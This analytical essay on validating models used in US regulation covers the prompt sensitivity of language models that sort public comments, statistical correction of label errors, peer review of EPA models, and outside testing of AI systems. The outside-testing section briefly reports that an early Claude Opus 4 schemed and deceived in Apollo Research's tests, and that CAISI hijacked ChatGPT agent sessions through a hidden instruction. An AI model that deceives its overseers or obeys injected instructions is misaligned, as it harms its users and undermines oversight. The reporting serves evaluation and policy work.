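A language model's inputs are harder to list than a plume model's, which are few and each have a unit. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) lists the wording of the prompt, the names of the categories, and the choice and order of any worked examples. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) also lists irrelevant material in the prompt and the position of the relevant part. The random draw of tokens and the model's version also affect the output.

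The software around the model can also affect the results. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, counts the program that supplies a model's standing instructions and tools as part of the prompt. For an agency that sorts public comments, this software could include a program that extracts text from scanned letters, or one that cuts long letters to a maximum length. If the second program cuts off the last page, where a lawyer has put the main objection, the letter will be sorted wrongly however the prompt is worded.

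The National Research Council wanted a regulatory model's results to be "insensitive to factors that should not affect them". A language model that sorts comments should respond to what a letter says, but not to a stray space or to whether the instructions say "sort" or "classify". Much of sensitivity analysis for language models is therefore a search for faults. AERMOD should respond to the wind, so a large effect of wind speed is a reason to get better weather data, whereas a large effect of a stray space suggests that the language model is unreliable.

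### How much the wording matters

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed prompt details such as spacing, capitalization and the separators between items without changing the meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats reached 76 percentage points. Those models are long out of date, but researchers have kept repeating the experiment on newer ones.

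*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to the questions in eight well-known benchmarks. The changes introduced typing errors, removed words, added stray characters at the start or end, added unnecessary context, or paraphrased the question. Reviewers judged that 99.8 per cent of the altered questions they checked still contained everything needed to answer them. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

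| Model | Errors in words | Stray characters | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Even these models are no longer the best available, and GPT-5 would probably have done better with more reasoning. The first column may matter more to an agency than the last, because staff can choose the wording of their own prompt but can't correct the spelling of everyone who writes in.

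Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in whether answers were right into two shares. One arises because some questions are harder than others, and the other because the same question gets a right answer in one form and a wrong one in another. With only these two inputs, the second share is the total Sobol index of the prompt. It was roughly half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. A large share can still be a small effect, since a model that gets nearly everything right has little variance to divide. They also ran each question only once in each form, so some of the apparent effect of wording may be random variation between runs.

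The changes also interacted. On one benchmark, some pairs of changes cut the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by up to about 45 per cent, far more than either change alone, and the result depended on which change came first. Testing one change at a time would not have revealed these interactions.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that scoring methods caused much of the reported sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. One common automatic method compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options. Under this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a second language model read the written answers and judged whether they were right. Gemma-2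 had usually written the correct answer, even with templates for which the first method gave it a low score.

This is a strong result, and it probably explains some of the most dramatic early numbers. But an average can stay steady while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were consistently right or consistently wrong. For the other 27 per cent, at least one template changed the outcome. An agency that wants only the proportion of letters opposing a rule can accept this if the errors cancel out, but that doesn't help a company whose technical objection is misclassified under one wording.

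The pattern in the two-by-two table appeared in Messing's experiment. Three language models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, using several wordings of the instructions. Messing calculated how much each choice contributed to the uncertainty in the overall safety rate. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent and the average effect of wording for less than 0.5 per cent, but the interaction between the two accounted for 12.4 per cent. A wording that made one judge stricter made another more lenient, so the effects nearly cancelled out on average, and someone who looked only at that average would have stopped testing the wording.

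### Estimates that change sign

Agencies often want to use a model's labels in a further calculation, for example to see whether small businesses object to a rule more often than large ones. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) examines how errors in the labels affect such calculations.

They gave news headlines from 2019 about some 6,000 listed companies to five OpenAI models, and asked whether each headline was good, bad or neutral news for the company. They used nine prompts. Some asked for a different answer format, some told the model to act as a finance expert, and some told it to think carefully. Any of the 45 combinations would have looked reasonable in a published paper. For each one, they estimated how the "good news" label related to the company's share price over the next ten days. The middle 90 per cent of the estimates ran from −1.58 to +1.19, so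 one researcher could have reported that prices fall after good news and another that they rise. (The calculation also included the model's rating of how strong the news was, so these numbers are not simply the average return after a good headline.)

A second test, on the policy topics of 10,000 bills in the US Congress, gave less dramatic results. The size of the estimates varied a good deal between prompts and models, but the same middle range included both positive and negative values for only one of 15 relationships.

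High overall accuracy doesn't protect against this, because the damage depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a model labels 95 per cent of letters correctly, but most of its mistakes are letters from small businesses that it wrongly marks as hostile. The results will then show a difference between small and large businesses that doesn't exist.

Ludwig and colleagues recommend an old remedy from statistics. People label a small random sample by hand, and the researcher measures how the model's errors in that sample relate to the variable of interest. The corrected estimate is

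β_corrected = β_model − λ

where β_model is the estimate from the model's labels and λ is the result of running the same calculation on the errors, meaning the model's label minus the human one.

In the simplest case, the correction is subtraction. Suppose a model marks 60 per cent of 10,000 comments as opposed to a rule. Staff read 250 at random and find that the model wrongly marked 25 as opposed and missed 5 that were. The model overcounted by 20 in 250, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected figure is 52 per cent, with a standard error of about 2.1 points. Using only the staff's reading of the 250 would have given a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the model's labels improve the estimate even though they are biased.

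Ludwig and colleagues tried this on the bills, which trained people had already labelled. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250 of them. With GPT-5 nano, intervals meant to contain the right answer 95 per cent of the time typically did so 78 per cent of the time without the correction and 93 per cent with it. In the worst twentieth of cases, the uncorrected intervals contained it less than 39 per cent of the time. Revealing 125 labels instead of 250 gave similar results. The corrected estimates were also more accurate, on average, than estimates from the hand-labelled bills alone.

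The correction makes the choice of prompt much less important, because the corrected results from every prompt estimate the answer that the human readers would have given. This also limits cheating. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues, who found that someone free to choose the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68 per cent of statistically significant results. An agency under pressure to find that the public supports its rule would have the same freedom, and outsiders would see only the prompt it chose.

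But the correction fixes only the totals, not the labels on individual letters. Staff caught the mistake in 25 of the sampled letters, which suggests that about 1,000 letters in the whole collection have it, and nobody knows which. The correction also requires human labels that people trust, and these aren't available if readers can't agree on what counts as opposition.

### What range of prompts?

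Testing many variants is practical with language models. A climate modeller may wait weeks for one more run, but an agency can send 10,000 letters through nine combinations of prompt and model for a modest price. Messing found that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost. Going up to five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the cost.

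Repeating the same prompt is the least useful way to spend a testing budget. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates why with simulated ratings of short texts. Agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model was about 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 when variation across prompts and models also counted as error. Five runs with the same prompt and model raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. The exact numbers depend on Kishore's assumptions, but the reasoning is general. Repetition averages out only the random variation between runs, and a prompt that distorts a model's ratings will usually distort them every time. Kishore also built in a bias towards longer texts, which neither the reliability figures nor the comparison with human ratings revealed.

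The difficulty is deciding which variants to test. An air modeller can take the range of wind speeds from the local weather record, and a hydrologist knows roughly how porous rock can be, but there is no such record for prompts. Kishore calls the choice of admissible prompts "a substantive decision, not a technical one". Wordings that differ too much may amount to different questions and make a model look unstable. Nearly identical wordings will make it look steady, so an agency that wants a reassuring result can choose those.

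Published results on prompt sensitivity are hard to compare because nobody has agreed on a standard set of variations. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance to changes in the prompt, whereas *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found the prompt's share small beside other sources. Both may be right, because Romanou and colleagues varied the spelling, while *Knowledge without Wisdom* compared three general styles of prompting. They also divided up different totals. An agency therefore could not use either result to predict what to expect from its own letters.

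Kishore advises fixing the instructions that define the task, varying only features that shouldn't matter, and having two experts confirm beforehand that the versions are equivalent. This is practical, and an agency could publish the variants in its proposal for others to add to. But the advice is harder to follow than it sounds. "Is this letter for or against the rule?" and "Does the writer oppose the rule?" look like the same question, but they can have different answers when a letter supports the rule and objects to one clause.

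Outsiders also have less basis for challenging a prompt's wording than for challenging a discount rate. The discount rate has a meaning apart from the model, so an economist, a philosopher or a White House official can argue that 2 per cent is too low. If a language model sorts letters differently when the prompt begins "You are an expert", nobody can say which beginning is correct. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) coded 50 prompts by six features to look for an explanation of such differences. The features included length, choice of verb and whether the prompt assigned the model a role, and the paper compared them with how well different models agreed when using each prompt. None of the six explained the agreement better than a random grouping of the prompts did.

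Some parts of a prompt do have a meaning that people can dispute. If an agency tells a model to mark each letter "for" or "against", a trade association can object that its members want a different rule, so neither label fits. Saltelli's auditors would recognise this as an objection to the framing, and a commenter can make it without knowing how the model works.

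## Peer review and independent challenge

During notice and comment anyone can criticise a model, but nothing ensures that a qualified person with no stake in the outcome has checked it. Agencies fill this gap with peer review, in which outside specialists examine a draft. The White House budget office made this a general duty in a bulletin of December 2004, printed in the Federal Register (2005). Under the bulletin, a public comment period doesn't count as peer review, even if experts submit comments.

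### How a review works

The duty covers scientific information, including models, that will have "a clear and substantial impact" on important public policies or private decisions. Stricter rules apply to "highly influential" assessments, which are those that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year or are novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, the budget office kept significant authority to decide which assessments qualify.

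The agency normally picks the reviewers, although it can hire another organisation to do so. It must look for expertise and a range of scientific views, and check each reviewer's investments, employers and consulting income. Nobody who helped develop the model may review it. For a highly influential assessment, the agency must also exclude its own scientists, with rare exceptions, and avoid using the same reviewer repeatedly.

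Reviewers with a range of views are less likely to all miss the same mistake. If five reviewers judge independently and each has an even chance of spotting an error, all five will miss it about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If they share the same blind spots, the figure could be close to 50 per cent, in which case four of the five add almost nothing.

The agency then gives the reviewers a list of questions, called a charge, which covers scientific and technical matters and leaves policy to the agency. Reviewers of AERMOD could judge whether its equations suit a mountain valley, but not how much pollution to allow there. Science and policy are harder to separate when an agency has built caution into the model, for instance by assuming that a chemical sinks quickly through soil.

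The agency must give reviewers of a highly influential assessment enough information to understand the data, methods and assumptions behind it. Where practical, the agency should also pass on any important public comments. It then publishes the reviewers' names, their report, including any dissent, and its own written response. The agency can reject the advice, but its response must state where it agrees or disagrees, what it will do, and why that is enough. The exchange goes into the administrative record.

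An agency head can waive or postpone a review for a "compelling rationale". The bulletin also exempts financial forecasts and most decisions on individual permits and products. A regulator deciding whether to approve one company's language model could therefore usually skip peer review, unless it judged the case novel or likely to set a precedent. Nobody can sue to enforce the bulletin itself.

President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, left this procedure in place and added no rule about who chooses the reviewers. It listed "unbiased peer review" as one of nine features of good science and required agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings, within legal limits. It also put political appointees in charge of handling alleged violations.

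### EPA's Science Advisory Board

Congress created a standing Science Advisory Board for EPA in 1978. The head of EPA appoints the members, and smaller panels do most of the detailed work at public meetings.

The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Review of the Draft Chloroform Risk Assessment* (2000), for example, came from a subcommittee that met for two days in October 1999 to consider whether EPA should revise its draft assessment of chloroform or part of its proposed guidelines on cancer risk. EPA wanted answers about the guidelines within three weeks of the meeting. The final letter reached the head of EPA six months after the meeting.

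Because the agency appoints its advisers, it has a good deal of influence over the advice it gets. In 2017 EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory committees, arguing that the money made them less independent, but it did not bar scientists who worked for industry. Under the 2004 bulletin, grants won in open competition generally raise no such concern. A federal court threw out EPA's policy in 2020. In January 2025 the incoming administration dismissed the entire board.

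### Peer review in court

McGarity and Wagner found that courts rarely require peer review of a model unless a statute does. They also found signs that an agency carries a heavier burden if it goes against a neutral body of experts. Their main example is the D.C. Circuit's chloroform decision of 2000.

Water companies add chlorine to kill germs, and this produces chloroform, which causes tumours in rodents at high doses. EPA lacked good evidence of a safe dose, so it followed its usual practice and proposed a goal of zero for chloroform in drinking water. An expert panel working under EPA's auspices then concluded that chloroform probably causes cancer by killing cells, which regrow, rather than by damaging DNA. If so, a dose too small to kill cells should be harmless.

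EPA agreed, and calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion from the cancer data, with a thousandfold margin of safety. It then proposed 300, because chloroform can damage the liver at lower doses. But in December 1998 it went back to zero, saying it needed to consult its Science Advisory Board before departing from a long-held policy and could not do so before Congress's deadline.

The opinion, reprinted as Environmental Law Reporter's *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), was based on the Safe Drinking Water Act's requirement that EPA use "the best available, peer-reviewed science". The judges held that EPA could not reject the best evidence it had just because later evidence might contradict it, "a possibility that will always be present". EPA also wanted to reconsider its assumption that drinking water accounts for 80 per cent of people's exposure to chloroform.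 Lowering the figure to 20 per cent would have cut the goal from 300 to about 70. The judges thought this might justify a goal of 70, but not zero.

The decision gives limited support to a general rule about expert advice, because EPA had publicly accepted the panel's conclusion and a specific statute required it to act on the science. An agency that disagreed with its reviewers from the start, and explained why, would be in a much better position. EPA released the Board's draft report on the day of the oral argument, and the Board agreed with the panel.

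In 1993 EPA classified second-hand smoke as a known cause of cancer and estimated that it killed about 3,000 non-smokers a year through lung cancer. The law authorising the research required EPA to consult a group that included representatives of industry, the states, scientists and public-interest organisations, but EPA used its Science Advisory Board instead. In 1998 the trial judge set aside most of the report. He ruled that the board was no substitute for the required group, and that EPA might well have reached a different conclusion if it had dealt with the industry's objections during the research.

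He also criticised EPA for using a 90 per cent confidence interval instead of the usual 95, which made it easier to find a statistically significant risk. One of EPA's reviewers had objected to this, which helped the tobacco companies. A review can therefore weaken an agency's case if the agency doesn't answer the reviewers properly.

In *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corporation* (2002), the Fourth Circuit reversed the ruling because the report bound nobody and so could not be challenged in court. The court did not decide whether EPA had consulted the right people. The law on indoor air called for a group that represented interests, whereas the 2004 bulletin tells agencies to look for expertise and examine financial ties to regulated companies. A tobacco company's scientist would therefore be an obvious choice for a panel under the law but a doubtful one under the bulletin.

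### The 2025 climate report

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to write a review of climate science. Wright called them "a diverse team of independent experts" in a foreword reproduced in Curry's *New Climate Assessment Report from US DOE* (2025). But all five were known for disagreeing with mainstream climate researchers, according to Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025). EPA cited their report 22 times when it proposed to repeal the endangerment finding, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law*.

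The Energy Department's climate report took four months to write. The Japan Times (2025) reported that comprehensive climate assessments generally take several years, hundreds of experts and several rounds of public review. The department said that its own researchers and policy experts had reviewed the report internally, according to Inside Climate News' *Dozens of Scientists Call DOE Climate Report ‘Fundamentally Incorrect’*. Wright also invited public comment. Neither step would satisfy the 2004 bulletin if the report was "highly influential", as a controversial report that supports repealing national climate policy clearly seems to be.

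Outside scientists organised their own review. *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) had more than 80 contributors, who wrote over 430 pages in less than a month. They alleged many errors and omissions in the DOE report, and Robert Kopp said it had misrepresented his research. They also objected that the working group had met in secret and that its report had not had a proper peer review. According to The Guardian's *Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science* (2025), they argued that this violated the aims of the administration's own order of May 2025.

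This review was not independent in the bulletin's sense either. The contributors organised themselves, and at least one was defending his own work. But they went through the report section by section, so readers can compare each objection with the studies it concerns.

Koonin had not yet read the response in detail but welcomed it as the kind of discussion he had hoped for. Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, complained of "whining and posturing" by climate scientists and saw very little serious, constructive criticism from them. The department disbanded the group on 3 September, the day after the outside review appeared, and climate scientists at the blog RealClimate expected that nobody would now answer the comments properly. Under the bulletin, the department would have had to answer its reviewers in writing even after disbanding the group.

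The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires advisory groups to hold open meetings and have a fair balance of views. E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reported that the government eventually stopped contesting the claim that it had broken transparency law. The government also did not dispute claims that the meetings were closed and the membership unbalanced, according to a news report reposted by the International District Energy Association (2026).

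On 30 January 2026 the judge declared that the Act applied to the group, according to the summary in the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He was satisfied that the government had repaired the harm by releasing its records, and he dismissed EPA because there was no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act. A week earlier he had ordered the department to name the federal employees who had reviewed the report, and the bulletin would have required those names from the beginning.

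The judgment did not settle whether the report's science was right. The courts may never have to decide how much weight the report deserved, because the final repeal does not dispute climate science. The group's balance mattered most while EPA was drafting its proposal, but the judge ruled almost five months after the group had disbanded.

### Effective challenge in banks

A bank's model reviewers usually work for the bank, so they can't be as independent as an outside panel. The Federal Reserve and the other bank regulators instead ask for "effective challenge". Under their 2026 guidance, which does not cover generative AI, challengers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence" to get it changed.

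Peer reviewers don't have this last power. The Science Advisory Board can tell EPA that a model is wrong, and EPA can explain in reply why it will use the model anyway. Suppose a validator finds that a bank's lending model relies on data from years of very low unemployment. A validator with enough standing can make the developers refit the model, or limit the loans it may approve until they do. A validator without that standing can only report the problem, and the bank can keep using the model as it is.

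The regulators don't require validators to sit in a particular part of the organisation, and say the rigour of the review matters more. But they warn that developers and validators may have conflicting incentives. They also let a bank use a model before validation if the business need is urgent, provided the bank gives more attention to the model's limits and considers extra controls.

Urgency can also undermine the review, as happened at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012 one of its trading units adopted a new model of how much it could lose in a day, and the reported figure fell by about half. Part of the calculation should have divided the difference between two rates, a and b, by their average. A spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

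(a − b)/(a + b) = ½ × (a − b)/[(a + b)/2]

The error probably halved the measured volatility. The bank's own investigation, published in 2013, found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the traders wanted the model quickly, and that they may have been more willing to overlook its flaws. The unit lost about $6 billion in 2012. The error did not cause the bad trades, but it made them look safer. The reviewers had the formal power to refuse approval, but that power does little good when reviewers feel unable to use it.

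### Outside tests of language models

Developers of language models have internal testing teams and let outsiders test some models. The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR and Apollo Research are two of the best-known independent groups. In all four cases in the table, which date from 2024 and 2025, the developer chose the tester or agreed to the test voluntarily.

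| Model | Tester | Access and time | Who published the findings | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (2024) | UK and US government institutes | A limited period before release | The institutes, four weeks after release | No reported change |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Apollo Research | An early version | Anthropic, in its system card | Anthropic released a later version |
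| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | Four weeks before release, including the model's written reasoning | METR, after OpenAI approved the text | No reported change |
| ChatGPT agent (2025) | CAISI | An early look, then tests of the released product | OpenAI, in a company post | OpenAI fixed two flaws after release |

Apollo gave the strongest advice after testing an early version of Claude Opus 4. It found that the model schemed and deceived so often that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even for use inside the company. Anthropic said that further training had largely fixed the problem in the version it released. This looks like effective challenge, although the evidence for the fix came mainly from Anthropic's own tests. A bank's validator would normally want to test the repaired model before approving it.

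CAISI tested ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, and found that an attacker could take over the agent's session about half the time by combining two security flaws with a hidden instruction. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. This kind of finding is easy to act on because the tester can demonstrate the attack and then check that it no longer works.

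The British institute had unusually deep access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI, the institute could use versions of the models with some safeguards removed and read the reasoning of an internal safety monitor. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to changes.

METR tested GPT-5 and also had OpenAI answer a list of questions about how it trained the model, which helped METR judge whether its test results might be misleading. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways METR examined, but it had to take many of the answers on trust. Because the answers included confidential information, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before it was published, a condition METR disclosed. The 2004 bulletin also protects trade secrets, but it requires the agency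 to publish either each reviewer's comments word for word or a group report that includes any dissent.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act lets developers of the most powerful general-purpose models run the required tests themselves. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also promise to bring in independent evaluators. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

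The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance when a developer's documents don't show whether it has complied. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. This arrangement is stronger than any in the table because the developer doesn't choose the evaluator and can't call off the evaluation.

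US state laws are weaker. Under a California law in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish their approach to using outside evaluators for catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far such evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly independent audits, but the governor vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows the California law and doesn't require outside review either.

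### What the reviewers lack

The chloroform panel had a theory linking how a chemical causes harm to whether a small dose is safe. If a chemical damages DNA, even a small dose may carry some risk, but if it only kills cells, there should be a safe dose. The experts could look for evidence of either mechanism, and both sides knew what the answer would imply. Reviewers of language models have very little theory of this kind. If METR's testers can't get a model to do something dangerous, the model may be unable to do it, or the testers may not have found the right prompt. They have no accepted theory for deciding how long to keep trying.

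Short review times make this worse. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, whereas the Science Advisory Board took six months from its meeting to its final letter on a single chemical that scientists had studied for decades. A developer that has announced a launch date has good reason not to wait six months, and a competitor may release a similar model in the meantime. EPA's experience suggests that a regulator shouldn't delay all use of a model until the reviewers finish. It can allow limited use first, as a bank may do with an urgent model, and widen that use when the results come in.

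The evaluators also depend on developers for access. Even if no one threatens it, a group that publishes a harsh report may wonder whether it will get the next model early, and its work is much less useful without early access. Agencies have similar power over their peer reviewers, but a toxicologist whom EPA doesn't invite back can still read the studies and publish a criticism. An evaluator without access can test a model only after release, and usually can't see how the developer trained it.

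Few people can do this work, and many of them work for the developers, or used to and own shares. The bulletin's rules on conflicts would exclude some of the best-informed reviewers, and its advice to rotate reviewers would be hard to follow when a handful of organisations do most of the testing. The shortage is less serious when a model has one narrow job. If an agency uses a language model to extract results from toxicology studies, any competent toxicologist can compare a sample of the extracts with the originals without knowing how the network works or asking the developer for anything. Someone else will still have to check the studies for hidden instructions.

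## Unwanted effects of having to defend models

An agency that publishes a model's weaknesses for reviewers to examine also gives its opponents something to quote in court. Wagner and colleagues argue that this legal pressure, together with unrealistic ideas of what models can do, makes regulatory models worse and agencies less open about them. One of the three, Pasky Pascual, had firsthand experience of the problem from running EPA's council on regulatory models.

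### Models as answer machines

They argue that lawmakers and officials tend to want an "answer machine" that settles the question, while modellers use a model to explore how a system might behave under different assumptions, and often prefer to run several. Some statutes practically require an answer machine. Under the Clean Water Act, a state has to work out how much of a pollutant a river can take and still meet its quality standard, and then divide that amount among the polluters. This is hard to do if the model gives only a range, such as 40 to 90 tonnes a year.

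So agencies report a single number. In 1994 the National Research Council criticised EPA for reporting health risks this way, because it "suppresses information about sources of error". A single number also protects officials, who can tell critics that the decision came from the model. Wagner and colleagues cite studies, on subjects from cancer risk to forest planning, in which agencies presented policy choices as technical results. If EPA builds caution into a model and reports only the final concentration, nobody outside the agency can tell how much of the figure comes from that caution rather than from the chemistry.

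The argument is less convincing about judges. Wagner and colleagues think most courts defer to models because they assume anything mathematical is correct. But McGarity and Wagner, who had read many of the same opinions seven years earlier, concluded that judges know models are imperfect. In *Small Refiner* the court wrote that "any model is an abstraction from and simplification of the real world", and still deferred. A likelier reason is that judges don't think they could do the science better. If so, agencies have less to fear from admitting uncertainty than the 2010 article suggests.

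### Uncertainty as ammunition

If people expect a definite answer from a model, an opponent can discredit the model by showing that it doesn't give one, without offering a better model or another explanation of the evidence. This kind of attack is always possible because every model contains assumptions that someone can dispute.

Climate modellers have published many caveats that lawyers could use against their models. Farber (2007), in *Climate Models*, collected some from that year's report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and called such phrases "music in the ears of cross-examiners". The panel's scientists wrote that most models had systematic biases in the Southern Ocean and that "important deficiencies" remained in simulating clouds and tropical rain.

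Farber nevertheless expected courts to accept the models. More than 600 volunteers had sent in 30,000 comments on drafts of the report, and 18 modelling groups had run the same experiments and let outsiders analyse the results. If a lawyer quotes the caveats, the other side can therefore reply that the modellers found these faults themselves by looking hard for them. Farber also noticed that people who dismiss climate models as uncertain often put great trust in economic models of what cutting emissions would cost, even though he considered the economic models much less advanced.

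The Data Quality Act gave critics a way to attack a model even when no rule depended on it. The Act, which Congress passed as two paragraphs in a spending bill for 2001, lets affected people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. In February 2003 the Competitive Enterprise Institute used the Act to ask the White House science office to stop distributing the national climate assessment, a government report on how climate change might affect the United States. The institute was a campaign group partly funded by industries that stood to lose from limits on carbon.

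In its petition, the group argued that the assessment's models could not simulate the current climate. It also argued that they predicted faster warming in the atmosphere than at the surface, when the opposite was happening, and extra warming at the poles, which it said were cooling. The group called the models "junk science" because observations had not verified them.

Comparing a model with observations is a valid way to criticise it, but the group treated every mismatch as the model's fault, even though observations can also be wrong. In 2005 researchers found errors in the satellite temperature record that accounted for much of the apparent conflict between atmospheric and surface temperatures. The petition also asked for the whole report to be withdrawn, not for a figure to be corrected. The group sued later in 2003 and dropped the case after the science office added a notice that the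 assessment had not gone through its data-quality procedures.

McGarity and Wagner expected the Act to make little difference in court, because a non-binding report usually can't be challenged there. The Fourth Circuit went further in 2006 and held that the Act gives no one a legal right to correct information. But agencies still have to answer petitions filed under the Act, which takes time. Parties that benefited from delay filed all but one of the early petitions against EPA. Most of these petitions challenged a model's cautious assumptions, which are a matter of policy, rather than its data.

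McGarity and Wagner advised agencies to "think twice" before releasing a model ahead of a proposed rule. This is sound legal advice, but it discourages agencies from getting outside criticism when it is most useful, while the modellers can still easily change the model.

### Hidden limits and needless detail

Some courts have made it risky for agencies to admit uncertainty. In *Leather Industries*, the case about sewage sludge, EPA also had to decide how much selenium in soil would harm plants. With only preliminary research available, it chose a level partly by judgement. The D.C. Circuit called this "sheer guesswork", but did not suggest that EPA had ignored relevant evidence or explain how it might get more. McGarity and Wagner say that such rulings "effectively penalize" agencies for being explicit about uncertainty. They add that EPA sometimes overcompensated by concealing weaknesses,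 and then lost before other judges because it had not explained itself.

An agency can therefore lose by saying too much or too little, but most of the defeats that McGarity and Wagner found came from saying too little. Admitting a weakness can also help. In *Huls America v. Browner* (1996), a manufacturer wanted EPA to take an industrial chemical off its list of extremely hazardous substances. EPA conceded that its animal studies resembled real exposure only in a catastrophe such as an explosion, but said it had to plan for the worst case. The court upheld the listing.

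Neither article counts how often agencies hide a model's limits, which would be hard to do. The best evidence is *Technocracy and Democracy* (Fine and Owen, 2005), a case study of the 1994 plan for reducing ozone in California's San Joaquin Valley, a farming region with some of the country's worst air. In passages that Wagner and colleagues quote, Fine and Owen found that the plan acknowledged uncertainty in general terms but was too vague for a reader to tell how the planners had dealt with any particular source of it. They also observed that officials and their lawyers may not want to hear about uncertainties they will later have to defend.

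The same reluctance can extend to testing. The National Research Council warned in 2007 that an agency with determined opponents might think it unwise to evaluate a model thoroughly, because the evaluation would document everything that needed improving. Agencies may also avoid updating a model for fear of reopening the whole rule to comment and litigation. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit let EPA make small technical changes to emissions budgets without a new round of comment, so Wagner and colleagues overstate the point when they say that even minor adjustments legally require reopening the rule.

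Modellers can also respond to critics by adding detail. In 1985, two specialists wrote that federal risk calculations could be so complicated that even the assessors did not fully understand them. Wagner and colleagues also cite the federal acid rain programme, which produced a model "capable of dazzling resolution" but published its final report five years after Congress had moved on from the science to who should pay. Simpler models would have been more useful. It isn't clear that fear of critics caused the extra detail, though. Scientists with a large budget may add detail because they find it interesting, so this is the least certain step in the argument.

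### Who can still take part

Whatever its cause, a model's complexity keeps some people from taking a full part in decisions. Environmental law requires plans to rest on science and also gives the public a say in them. Fine and Owen describe how these requirements conflict, because the science is often a complex simulation that most of the public can't follow. A farmworker in the San Joaquin Valley whose child has asthma may comment on the ozone plan but can't check the chemistry behind it, while an oil company can hire someone to check it.

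The duty to answer critics mostly helps those who can afford to produce criticism. Wagner and colleagues cite a study which found that businesses were the main outside participants in rulemaking, and that agencies changed their final rules to suit businesses but not other groups. *The Ends of Uncertainty* (Fine 2003) drew on interviews with planners, modellers, industry representatives and environmentalists in the valley, where planning remained controversial despite millions of dollars spent on improving the science. Fine and Owen suspected that a more varied and expert group of participants would have caught errors in the valley's models.

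A language model could be easier for the farmworker to test than an ozone model, if the agency gives her access. She can type in her own letter and see whether the model files it under health or general opposition. One wrong answer is weak evidence about the error rate, but it may be enough to make the agency look for similar errors.

### Errors that critics corrected

Having to defend models in public has also improved them. The clearest example in McGarity and Wagner's review is *American Iron and Steel Institute v. EPA* (1997), the industry challenge to EPA's Great Lakes guidance. The challengers found a mathematical error in EPA's value for the health effects of PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. Before the oral argument, EPA asked the court to send the calculation back. It redid the calculation and published a new rule before the court issued its opinion on the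 other issues. EPA also agreed to use a newer study, which the industry preferred, of how strongly PCBs cause cancer.

An agency can easily concede an arithmetic mistake because it doesn't have to give up a policy. McGarity and Wagner thought the court's opinion implied approval of what EPA had done, so admitting the error did the agency little harm. Still, the mistake had survived EPA's own checks, and the people who found it had a financial reason to keep looking.

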